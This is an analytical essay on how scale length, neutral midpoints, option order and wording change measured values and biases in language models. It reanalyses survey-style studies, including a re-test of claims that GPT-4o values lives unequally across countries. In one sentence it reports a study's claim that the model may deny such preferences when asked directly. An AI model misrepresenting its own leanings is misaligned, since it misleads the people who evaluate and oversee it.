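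### Are format effects larger than cultural differences?

Khan and colleagues conclude that changes in presentation often have a larger effect than real differences between cultures. They measure those differences by the standard deviation of the country averages, 0.114, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the average of all the countries. This is a fairly low threshold for their claim. If the country averages follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two randomly chosen countries is 2/√π ≈ 1.13 standard deviations, or 0.13, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 15 countries is about 3.5 standard deviations, or 0.40. A format effect just above 0.114 is therefore slightly smaller than the average gap between two countries and much smaller than the gap between the extremes.

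However, 0.114 may also be too high a figure to compare M with. The paper doesn't explain whether it is the spread of countries on a typical question or the spread of their averages over all the questions. The averages would be closer together, because a country can be above average on the importance of religion and below average on something else, and such differences partly cancel out. If 0.114 is the figure for a typical question, M should be compared with a smaller number, and the case for the paper's conclusion is stronger than it looks.

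The comparison is harder to justify for the individual answers, because a country's average combines many people's answers and can change by tiny amounts. A model at temperature zero gives one answer, which either stays the same or moves by at least 0.333, almost three times the yardstick. As with majority answers, a slight change in the model's probabilities can therefore move the answer by a full step. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that always taking the most probable output gives wrong estimates of both how well models match survey data on average and how their answers are distributed. Khan and colleagues could have reduced this problem by sampling each answer many times and comparing the averages.

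Whether a shift of 0.114 matters also depends on what the researcher wants to know. A shift shared by all the questions hardly matters for a centred value profile, but it can change which country a model most resembles. For example, a model that averages 0.45 is closer to a country at 0.40 than to one at 0.55, but adding 0.114 raises its average to 0.564, which is closer to the second country.

Comparing A with M shows how much of a change is not shared. The standard deviation of the changes across questions is at least

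√(A² − M²).

For example, if A were 0.25 and M were 0.114, the changes would have a standard deviation of at least 0.22, about twice the shared shift. Centring would not remove any of this variation. On a value questionnaire, averaging several items into each score would remove some of it, but much of it would remain for a value with only three items.

### Cover letters rated on four, five and six points

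The cover-letter experiments test for cultural preferences in decisions rather than in stated opinions. They use the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism versus collectivism and long-term versus short-term orientation. Khan and colleagues took letters from a public dataset of 813, mostly for technology jobs, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in tones matching the two ends of each dimension. They randomly selected 100 letters per dimension, which gave 600 pairs, and checked some of the rewritten letters by hand.

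A model that consistently prefers the collectivist versions may have a collectivist leaning, or it may just be choosing the stronger application. An indulgent tone, for example, could make a letter less persuasive to almost any employer.

To test scale length, the researchers used scales with four, five and six options. The table shows the normalised score for each phrase.

| Phrase | Four options | Five options | Six options |
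|---|---|---|---|
| Not likely at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very unlikely | (none) | (none) | 0.20 |
| Somewhat unlikely | (none) | 0.25 | (none) |
| Unlikely | 0.33 | (none) | 0.40 |
| Neutral | (none) | 0.50 | (none) |
| Likely | 0.67 | (none) | 0.60 |
| Somewhat likely | (none) | 0.75 | (none) |
| Very likely | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Extremely likely | (none) | (none) | 1 |

The experiment therefore changes the wording along with the length, and only the five-point scale has a neutral midpoint. The same paper tests the midpoint separately, with questions about saving lives. A model that gives the same answer, "very likely", on every scale scores 1 with four or five options but 0.8 with six, a drop of a fifth of the range.

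Khan and colleagues set the effects of scale length beside those of three other changes. They told the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. They had it either compare two letters directly or rate each one separately. And they asked for a rating with or without two or three sentences of reasoning. These are the published effect sizes, with "n.s." for those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level:

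| Dimension | Scale length | Role | Comparing or rating separately | Required reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism–collectivism | 0.069 | 0.293 | 0.043 (n.s.) | 0.178 (n.s.) |
| Indulgence–restraint | 0.088 | 0.064 (n.s.) | 0.168 | 0.487 |
| Long-term–short-term orientation | 0.067 | 0.367 | 0.053 (n.s.) | 0.770 |
| Masculinity–femininity | 0.031 (n.s.) | 0.088 (n.s.) | 0.076 | 0.283 |
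| Power distance | 0.046 | 0.106 (n.s.) | 0.025 (n.s.) | 0.015 (n.s.) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.043 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.298 (n.s.) |

### Putting the effects in the same units

Scale length seems to matter least, but the columns aren't directly comparable. The figures for comparing letters and for reasoning are weighted mean differences. Those for length and role are weighted standard deviations of the averages:

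WSD = √(Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²),

where μ̄ is the weighted average over all the conditions. With two equally large groups, the WSD and the WMD are both half the difference between the averages. With three equal groups, the WSD is between 0.41 and 0.47 times the largest gap.

The choice of formula matters less than the units. The paper's general rule is to convert answers to a scale from 0 to 1, but it reports average ratings for long-term orientation that range from 2.92 to 3.74 between roles. These must be points on the original scale from 1 to 5. The gap of 0.82 points implies a WSD between 0.33 and 0.39, which fits the published 0.367. The role effects therefore have to be divided by four before they can be compared with the length effects, which are based on normalised ratings.

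The reasoning effects are probably also in original points, because one of the published values is 0.770, and the WMD of two equally large groups can't exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper compared joint and separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

The next table shows each result as the largest gap between two conditions, expressed as a percentage of the scale's range. The conversion assumes equal group sizes, three scale lengths, and scores normalised from 0 to 1 for the length experiment.

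| Dimension | Scale length | Role | Comparing or rating separately | Required reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism–collectivism | 15–17 | 16–18 | 4 | 9 |
| Indulgence–restraint | 19–22 | 3–4 | 17 | 24 |
| Long-term–short-term orientation | 14–16 | 21 | 5 | 39 |
| Masculinity–femininity | 7–8 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Power distance | 10–11 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 9–11 | 21 | 10 | 15 |

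On these assumptions, scale length matters about as much as role, with a larger effect on three dimensions and a smaller one on the other three. Scale length has a statistically significant effect on five of the six dimensions, while each of the other changes has one on three. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but I think role is a demanding comparison because a job applicant has a different stake in a cover letter from the manager who reads it.

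The reasoning column is the least reliable. An effect of 0.283 on masculinity is highly significant, while a slightly larger one of 0.298 on uncertainty avoidance is not significant. Unequal numbers of answers could explain this. If ratings average 3 in both conditions but the answers split 55 to 45 between them, the WMD is 0.30. The prompt is also ambiguous, because its instructions put the reasoning before the rating but the template underneath puts the rating first. A model that followed the template would have given its rating before writing any reasons.

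Scale length probably changed the profile across the six dimensions as well as the overall level, since its effect on indulgence is nearly three times its effect on masculinity. Chance may account for part of this difference. The wording of the options may too, because a model's average would drop on the six-point scale for dimensions where it often answered "very likely", but hardly move where it mostly answered "likely" or "unlikely".

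A gap of 20% of the range would be a full step on the PVQ, but expecting an effect that large there would be risky. The phrases in the length experiment suit ratings of single letters. If a longer scale lowered the ratings of the individualist and collectivist versions equally, the model's preference between them would not change. To show a change in cultural preference, the researchers would have to report the difference between the two versions for each scale length.

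### Evidence from 2026

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Khan and colleagues presented their results at a conference in June 2025. No one seems to have repeated the experiments on newer models, but two 2026 papers included similar reversals.

*AuAu* (2026) measures authoritarian attitudes in models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. When the researchers reversed the order of closed answer options, the average score across models rose by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13). The models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the order made little difference to which models appeared more authoritarian. Answers to individual questions may still have changed, because the correlation only compares overall scores.

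Individual answers moved much more in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers asked models to rate how much they would support tweets and news items, then reworded the prompt and reversed the five-point scale. After recoding, the two ratings of the same tweet differed by 1.05 points on average (26% of the range), and those of the same news item by 0.81 points (20%). About 29% of the tweet ratings moved by more than one point. Some of the movement may come from the new wording, since the experiment didn't test the reversed scale by itself.

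The two results are compatible because the tweet and news figures, like A, count every change regardless of direction, while increases and decreases can cancel out in the *AuAu* average, as in M.

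## Judging lives in different countries with and without a neutral option

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. To isolate the effect of the neutral midpoint, they compared a five-point scale with a four-point scale that used the same phrases but left out "no preference".

### How forced choices led to the claim

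Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the claim in *Utility Engineering*. They showed language models two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. They also swapped the order of the outcomes to even out position bias.

From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how desirable the model finds it. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

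P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For human lives, they varied both the country X and the number of people N, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

to each country. Comparing the curves gives an exchange rate between countries. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranks lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. They add that the model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them outright.

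An exchange rate of ten doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life. If two countries have the same a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so it can be high because b₁ and b₂ differ a lot or because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. With equal variances and a rate of ten, a model that chooses 100 lives over one life in the same country 99% of the time would favour one Japanese life over one American life 88% of the time. If it chose the 100 lives only 69% of the time, it would favour the Japanese life 60% of the time.

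### The re-test

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, also at a temperature of 1.0, to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They paired 11 countries from the original analysis in all 55 combinations and presented each pair three times in both orders, which gave 330 answers on each scale. The five options ran from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle.

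GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time it was available, so all 11 countries had a normalised score of 0.50. Some countries scored higher than others when the scale had no midpoint.

At this temperature, even an unlikely answer should turn up occasionally, so the unanimous result limits how likely other answers could be. If every answer had the same chance of being something other than "no preference", 330 neutral answers in a row would put that chance below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence.

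The ranking on the four-point scale is harder to judge. A simple position bias can't explain it, because if GPT-4o had always answered "somewhat prefer Option A", every country would have averaged 0.50 (0.667 when it came first and 0.333 when it came second). But random choices between the two "somewhat" options would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 between the highest and lowest of the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues chart the scores but don't test the ranking against chance or report how closely it matches the ranking in the original study. A close match would suggest that both sets of forced choices reflect the same leaning.

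A four-point scale can also magnify a slight preference. If GPT-4o always "somewhat" preferred the higher-ranked country, the top country would score 0.667 and the bottom one 0.333, however slight each preference was.

Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, a difference they acknowledge in a footnote. They also never varied the number of lives. Their experiment therefore produces no exchange rates and can't directly refute the figure of ten to one.

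### Created or revealed by the forced choice

Khan and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's apparent hierarchy is largely a product of the question format. It is also possible that the model has a weak but systematic leaning, which the neutral option hides and a forced choice reveals. The same underlying probabilities could produce both results. Take an invented example for one pair of countries:

| Answer | With "no preference" | Without it |
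|---|---|---|
| No preference | 99.5% | (none) |
| Somewhat prefer country 1 | 0.4% | 80% |
| Somewhat prefer country 2 | 0.1% | 20% |

The last column rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. A real model's probabilities might change in other ways when an option is removed, but the example shows how a leaning too rare to appear in 330 answers could dominate a forced choice. The experiment alone doesn't settle whether such a leaning should count as valuing some lives more.

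In an appendix written before the re-test, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models with no preference between two options tend to pick the same letter in both orders. For instance, GPT-4o chose A between a car and $3,000 whichever came first, but consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. If GPT-4o also expressed indifference between countries this way, the countries would have tied on the four-point scale, so a ranking that exceeded chance would be evidence of a leaning.

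But their evidence that models use position to express indifference is weaker than they suggest. They rely mainly on the finding that the fitted utilities predict new choices better after averaging over both orders. Averaging would remove a position bias whatever its cause, so the better predictions don't show that the bias expresses indifference. The car example doesn't show this either, because an ordinary position bias would also be most visible when two outcomes are nearly equal in value.

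"No preference" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the lives are equally valuable, that the choice depends on facts missing from the prompt, or that the model declines to rank people. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these meanings by offering 24 models both "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. Between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral, and Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", which does not mean that two values matter equally.

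The researchers then compared these rankings with the values the models favoured in 3,000 dilemmas that required them to choose one of two actions. When the abstract comparisons also forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When the model could answer neutrally and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose to about 0.7. If the forced answers had reliably reflected weak leanings, leaving those pairs out should have lowered the correlation, so the result favours the view that forced choices add noise.

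But this result doesn't easily apply to GPT-4o's judgements about countries. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that gave more than 99% neutral answers from the comparison, because they left too few choices to rank the values. GPT-4o would have been excluded under this rule in the re-test. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Leaving out neutral answers therefore helps only when enough decisive answers remain.

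*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gives more support to the idea of a hidden leaning. In its tests for social bias, models could answer "Skip" to yes–no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons. Models used these options, but their measured preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. How often a model abstained also had little to do with how strongly it leaned, and the paper warns that abstention rates alone give "a deceptive sense of safety". However, the wording of these options invites a refusal, whereas Khan and colleagues' midpoint can express a belief in equality.

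### What could separate the two explanations

A genuine leaning should remain when order and wording change. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages and several question framings and option labels, but each correlation covers a whole list of outcomes. Large differences between very good and very bad outcomes can keep the correlation high even if the ranking of similar outcomes changes. None of these variations included a neutral option.

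*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. For countries, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 89% to 95% of the choices left out of the fitting. Forced choices can therefore be very consistent, but an arbitrary rule for breaking ties can also produce consistent choices. A model that always chose the country whose name came first in the alphabet would give the same answer whichever country was listed first, and its choices would fit a utility ranking perfectly. Translating the names might expose this rule, but not one based on how often a country appears in the training data.

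Unequal numbers of lives would provide a sharper test. Suppose GPT-4o had to choose between saving five Americans and one Japanese person, but could also answer "no preference". If it valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the Japanese person. If it instead chose the five Americans, and also chose five Japanese people over one American, it would have to value the two countries' lives within a factor of five of each other. The neutral option would no longer be an easy way to express equality, because a model that valued every life equally would favour the larger group.

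Researchers could also test forced choice where they know that indifference is the right answer, as *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does. A prompt describes a user who is indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted finishes. The model then has to report the user's stated preference, make a forced choice, or choose with an "indifferent" option available. If a model correctly reports the indifference but consistently favours vivid finishes when forced to choose, the user's stated preferences can't explain that leaning.

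The most useful evidence about practical consequences would come from tasks that don't ask for a comparison of countries, such as allocating aid between individual applicants. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models chose their highest-utility outcome in over 60% of open-ended questions, but those questions still asked for a preference, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. A stable ranking of countries is therefore not enough to predict that a model would treat people from those countries unequally.

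### When models rarely choose neutrality

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) found the opposite pattern on political questions. The HARDCHOICES dataset covers issues on which people in the same ideological camp often disagree, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Both large and small models rarely gave neutral answers and were often incoherent. When they did take a stance, it was largely the same across models.

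Each question has a five-point scale with support for one policy at one end and support for the other at the opposite end. A respondent can't support both at once, which also prevents a tendency to agree with every statement from looking like support for two incompatible policies. Nikolaev presents the policies in both orders. This makes it possible to tell a neutral answer from inconsistent ones that happen to average out, as these invented answers show:

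| Answer in one order | Answer in the other | Second answer after recoding | Average | Difference | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | consistent support for one policy |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | indifference |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | preference for a position or number |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | stronger preference for a position or number |

The last three rows have the same average, but only one shows neutral answers. If r₁ and r₂ are the two answers before recoding, the difference between them after recoding is |r₁ + r₂ − 6|. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) also measures neutrality and consistency separately, and found that newer model versions were less consistent and more biased towards particular viewpoints.

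Changing the order doesn't reveal a habit of choosing the middle option. The tendency toward the middle that Rupprecht and colleagues found on World Values Survey questions could therefore have contributed to GPT-4o's unanimous answers about countries, but it is unlikely to explain them all. When Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters using the same five phrases, the ratings varied widely, although those results combine five models.

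The topic probably matters more. Choosing "no preference" between a Nigerian and a German life expresses the widely shared moral principle that people's lives are equally valuable, while choosing it between two energy policies just means having no opinion. A model trained to give socially acceptable answers may therefore firmly choose the neutral option when comparing lives and avoid it when comparing policies.

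Results for GPT-4o on other questions fit this explanation. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used models as judges on questions without a consensus. GPT-4o was neutral in 39% of comparisons on a set of moral cases but in less than 3% on two other sets. The format also affected how often models were neutral. Llama-70B was neutral in under 1% of comparisons on six sets of questions, but in 29% to 40% of its judgements when it assessed answers one at a time.

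Models also differ in how often they choose a neutral option on identical questions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to support, oppose or abstain on United Nations resolutions. On 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and China and Russia or the Soviet Union had supported, GPT-5 abstained 2.6% of the time, Gemini 5.0%, DeepSeek 16.5% and Claude Sonnet 30.3%. Abstaining has a diplomatic meaning that "no preference" lacks, so these rates do not directly measure indifference. However, the differences between models make it risky to generalise from GPT-4o alone.

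### Consequences for six-point questionnaires

Since the PVQ and MFQ-30 have no neutral option, their scores combine a model's leanings with whatever rule it uses to break ties. In the agreement part of the MFQ-30, an indifferent model has to choose between "slightly disagree", worth 2 points, and "slightly agree", worth 3. Each foundation has three agreement items. If the model chooses "slightly agree" on every loyalty item and "slightly disagree" on every authority item, loyalty gains 3 points over authority even though the model favors neither. That is six times the gap between the two foundations among politically moderate Americans.

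A similar problem can affect the PVQ when a model could plausibly answer either "not like me" or "a little like me". Choosing one rather than the other for every portrait of a value changes that value's raw score by a full step. This can't produce wider gaps, such as the one between benevolence and power for Qwen2.5-72B.

Adding a neutral option could hide a model's leanings. If the model chose it for every item, as GPT-4o did for every pair of countries, all the values would have the same score. It is better to give the model the questionnaire both with and without the option, and to report each value's share of neutral answers alongside its six-point score. If two values have similar scores and the model answers most of their items neutrally when it can, their order on the six-point scale is weak evidence that the model prioritizes one over the other.

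## Pew opinion questions with reworded, relabelled, longer and shorter scales

Testing scale length properly requires giving a model the same statement on several scales. Rupprecht and colleagues compared lengths across different questions, and Khan and colleagues changed the answer phrases along with the length. Experiments on American opinion questions come closer to this test, and three of them use the same collection, OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) from Pew Research Center surveys, because experts choose the topics, the questions are multiple choice, and human answers are available for comparison. Few of the questions measure a value the way a PVQ portrait does, and only about 40% have options clearly ordered from less to more.

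### Human response effects in base and tuned models

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed in one feature known to sway people's answers. The pairs covered five such effects, including the order of the options and whether the scale had an odd or even number of points. They collected many answers to both versions from language models and compared the change with the one survey researchers had found in people.

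As a control, they also made three alterations that don't affect people, such as typing errors. If a model reacts to a typing error as strongly as to a reversed list, its reaction to the list isn't evidence of a human-like order effect, because any change to the prompt would have done the same.

Tjuatja and colleagues compared base and chat models in the Llama 2 family. A base model has only been trained to continue text, while a chat model has been trained further, using people's ratings of its replies, to answer requests. The chat models reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people and more to the control changes. The extra training therefore seems to have made the models less sensitive to changes in the answer scale but more sensitive to misspelt words.

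Models that were unsure of their original answer rarely changed it significantly, whereas we would expect people with weak views to be the easiest to sway. This may be partly statistical, because a shift of the same size is harder to detect when a model's answers vary more. The random variation in an option's share is more than twice as large when a model splits its answers evenly between two options as when it splits them 95/5. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the comparison of base and chat versions covers only one model family.

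### The same statements on five scale lengths

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the scale length far more widely. They selected 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA and 360 from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and had a separate model turn the answer options into statements. One Pew question is whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical. The option "Men are better" became a full statement of that view, and the tested models rated how much they agreed with it.

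Each statement came with scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in two directions. The instruction-tuned models Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B rated every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 47,400 ratings per model for the Pew questions and 72,000 for BBQ.

The scales with 5 and 9 points have a midpoint and the others don't. Comparing 5 points with 9, or 4 with 10, therefore tests the effect of length separately from the effect of a midpoint, which neither Rupprecht and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues could do. The lists run from "1" for strong disagreement to strong agreement, or from "1" for strong agreement to strong disagreement, so the test of direction can't separate the effect of listing order from that of numbering direction.

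The length of the scale changed the distribution of answers more than its direction did, and the two-point scale produced a distribution unlike the others. But neither length nor direction systematically changed the bias score on BBQ. Both results can hold because of how that score is calculated.

### How a stable average can hide changed answers

One BBQ passage features a boy and a girl who stay behind after a maths class. In the ambiguous version, nothing indicates which of them is bad at maths. The model rates two statements, one that the boy is bad at maths and one that the girl is. Suppose g is its agreement with the statement about the girl and b its agreement with the one about the boy, each running from −1 to +1. The stereotype is that girls are worse at maths, so the average bias over the two ratings is

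B = (g − b) / 2.

Invented answers show how much this average can conceal:

| Answers | b | g | Bias B | Ratings that count as strongly stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Strongly disagrees with both | −1 | −1 | 0 | half |
| Strongly agrees with both | +1 | +1 | 0 | half |
| Disagrees about the boy, agrees about the girl | −1 | +1 | +1 | all |

Making the scale longer or shorter could move a model from the first row to the second. Every answer would then change by half the range, but the model's bias score would stay at zero. Half of the ratings in the second row count as strongly stereotyped because denying that the boy is bad at maths fits the same stereotype as claiming that the girl is bad at it.

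B depends on the difference in agreement between opposite statements, so a change of scale that raises agreement with both equally does not affect it. Reverse-keyed items protect a personality score in the same way. Raw scores on the PVQ and the MFQ lack this protection.

The gap between two values on the PVQ behaves more like B, so the stable bias scores are some evidence that changing the scale's length need not change how values rank. The evidence is weak, though, because the paired BBQ statements differ only in whom they describe, while the PVQ's portraits of tradition and hedonism have different content, so a new scale could easily affect one portrait more than the other.

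### Opposite extremes, or a refusal to guess

Merzlyakova and colleagues suspected that averages left out part of the picture, so they also calculated a polarisation index, which is the share of ratings on ambiguous passages that exceed 0.6 in the stereotyped direction. The table shows this index alongside the bias scores, which run from −100 to +100, for three ways of answering the same passages.

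| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, agreement scales | Bias, free text | Polarisation on agreement scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 | 22.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 | 24.4% |

On the agreement scales, about a quarter of Gemma's ratings are strongly stereotyped, but almost equally extreme ratings in the other direction cancel them, so its average bias is practically zero. Merzlyakova and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping that the average hides.

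The cancellation is real, but stereotyping is only one possible cause. A model that strongly rejects both statements because the passage supports neither would have an index of 50%. The paper acknowledges that strong disagreement may signal uncertainty. Comparing the two ratings for each passage could show whether the model is guessing, since a model that guesses would accept one statement and reject the other instead of rejecting both.

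A model that picked its answers at random would also produce an index of roughly this size, as the next table shows. Merzlyakova and colleagues count the exact midpoint as neutral on a scale with an odd number of options, and the central options, taken here to be the middle two, on a scale with an even number. The two-point scale has no neutral answer.

| Points on the scale | Options scored as neutral | Neutral by chance | Strongly stereotyped by chance |
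|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 5 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 5 and 6 | 20% | 20% |

Random answers would give an average index of 27% across the scales, or 22% without the two-point scale. Llama and Gemma fall between these two values. Only Mistral's ratings are clearly more extreme than random ones.

The paper found that longer scales drew fewer neutral answers. The same table shows that random answers would also produce a drop, from 50% neutral on four points to 11% on nine. On the four-point scale, the options counted as neutral are plain "disagree" and plain "agree". A model that agrees that the girl is bad at maths therefore gets credit for recognising that the passage doesn't provide the answer.

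The models rarely chose the midpoint on scales with an odd number of points, where its use is easiest to see. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that people, by contrast, often choose a midpoint to express neutrality, although they didn't put these statements to people. The result also differs from Rupprecht and colleagues' finding on World Values Survey questions, where a middle option drew all nine models' answers towards the centre of scales with four or five points. The difference in topic may explain this. "Neither agree nor disagree" is a more natural reply to a question about one's own priorities than to an unsupported claim about a particular girl, which a careful reader might reject.

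### Neutral answers outside the agreement scale

In multiple choice, the BBQ passages come with a neutral third option such as "Cannot be determined", and its position affected the results. Llama-3.1-8B classified 65.4% of the ambiguous passages as ambiguous when the options were ordered neutral, man, woman, and 38.5% when they were ordered woman, man, neutral. Mistral also did best with the neutral option first, at 82.9%, while Gemma did best with it last.

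Llama's result is surprising because the same model had strongly favoured the last option on World Values Survey questions. A position bias measured on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same model. The prompts also differ, because the BBQ options are lettered and the model must reply with a letter.

Order also affected the bias score. For passages that use words such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral scored +7.4 in one order and +30.7 in another. Both scores are larger than its overall score of +2.8 on the agreement scales.

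The ranking of the models reversed completely between multiple choice and free text, with Mistral going from most to least biased. The formula for ambiguous passages explains why. If u is the share of answers that correctly say the passage doesn't tell, and d is the stereotyped lean among the remaining answers, then

bias = (1 − u) · d.

In multiple choice, Mistral gave a neutral answer 63.5% of the time, so d is 0.164 / 0.365, or 0.45. In free text, it gave one 97.5% of the time, so d is 0.014 / 0.025, or about 0.56. The bias score fell from 0.164 to 0.014 because Mistral abstained more often. When it did name someone in free text, it leaned towards the stereotype at least as much as in multiple choice. The free-text value of d is based on only about 90 answers, so the apparent increase may be chance, but there is no sign of a decrease.

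Frequent neutral answers could hide a model's lean on a value questionnaire too, so it is worth reporting the average of the non-neutral answers alongside the share of neutral ones.

### Why two points stand apart

For the Pew questions, Merzlyakova and colleagues compared the models with the American public. They normalised the ratings, averaged them for each statement, and divided each average by the total for the question so that the results summed to 1. If m₁ to m_K are the average ratings of the statements for a question with K options, the share of option k is

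pₖ = mₖ / (m₁ + … + m_K).

They then measured how far these shares were from the Pew respondents' shares by averaging two distance measures that each run from 0 to 1.

Two-point scales produced a much worse match than the others, and from four points on the match was fairly stable. The paper suggests that precision stops improving at four points. The formula would produce some of this pattern even if a model's opinions never changed. Consider a model that agrees with one of three statements and disagrees with the other two, without strong feelings about any:

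| Scale | Average ratings | Resulting shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 points | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 5 points | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 60%, 20%, 20% |

If the public splits 50, 30 and 20%, half of the two-point distribution would have to move to match it, but only 5% of the four-point distribution and 10% of the five-point one. A two-point scale cannot record mild agreement, so it makes a moderate model look extreme.

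The direction of the scale made little difference on most scales, but Llama's distance from the public differed by 0.137 between the two directions of the two-point scale. That is large compared with its average distance of 0.171 over all the agreement scales. Neither of the other models showed such a gap. On a two-point scale, a slight preference for a number or a position can move an answer from one end of the range to the other, because there are no options in between.

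On two-point scales, when a statement expressed a neutral position, Mistral occasionally replied with a third option that it had not been given, "3 (There is no difference)". Such replies were very rare (there were only 30 invalid replies of any kind), and Merzlyakova and colleagues excluded them.

The models' closeness to the public also depended on the format. With the original multiple-choice options, Mistral was closest at 0.306 (lower is closer), followed by Llama at 0.317 and Gemma at 0.371. On the agreement scales the order was reversed, with Gemma at 0.157, Llama at 0.171 and Mistral at 0.233. All three were closer to the public on the agreement scales, but Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the conversion of ratings into shares. A model that gave every statement the same rating would get equal shares for all the options, which is a fairly close match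 whenever the public is divided.

The stability between four and ten points is the most relevant of these results for the PVQ and the MFQ-30, which both use six-point scales. It suggests that changing from six options to five or nine would matter much less than changing to two. However, the comparison uses the distance from human answers, averaged over 158 questions. Value scores are not measured against human answers, and scores on individual values could change while the average distance stayed the same. The three models are also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

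### Reworded scales in base and tuned models

Merzlyakova and colleagues tested only tuned models. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, also tested base models and used far more of the Pew questions. They asked eight models with publicly available weights, from four families, 1,235 of the questions, using five reworded answer scales, six orders of the options and four label formats. The abstract, published ahead of a workshop in late October 2026, gives the main results but no figures for individual models or scales.

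Base models failed the test badly. They favoured the first option, were influenced by the labels and often didn't produce a properly formatted answer. Some of their answers switched to the opposite side of the question when the scale changed.

A strong enough preference for the first option could cause such a reversal by itself. On a five-point scale with 3 as the neutral midpoint, let q again be the share of answers that go to the favoured option, here the first, and c the content score. The average is (1 − q) · c + q when the list starts at 1 and (1 − q) · c + 5q when it starts at 5. The two averages lie on opposite sides of the midpoint if

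q > |c − 3| / (|c − 3| + 2).

A model that would score 3.5 based on content alone would change sides if q were above 0.2, and one that would score 4 would change sides if q were above 1/3. As q rises, reversals should therefore occur first on questions where the content-based score is close to neutral.

Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about 50%. Variance is in squared units, so if it measures how far a model's answers spread across the versions of a question, the typical deviation falls by only about 29%, for example from one step to 0.7 of a step. That would still be enough to reorder values on the PVQ, where neighbouring scores often differ by only a few tenths of a step, though averaging several items per value would remove some of the variation.

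The abstract combines changes in wording, number of options, direction and order, so the halving can't be attributed to any one of them. In the Llama 2 comparison by Tjuatja and colleagues, tuning made the models less sensitive to changes in the answer options but more sensitive to typing errors, so its benefit doesn't extend to every kind of change.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found a similar contrast between base and tuned models without changing the scale. The study gave models descriptions of fictional people and situations and sampled 200 answers to each, on scales with five, seven or eleven points. Base models gave many more invalid answers than tuned models, and their valid answers varied more between attempts. Some of the instability that Kandlinger and colleagues found in base models may therefore be ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt.

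The tuned models in that experiment varied less than people do. But low variation alone proves little, since the two Llama models that Choi and colleagues excluded from their PVQ analysis were also very consistent.

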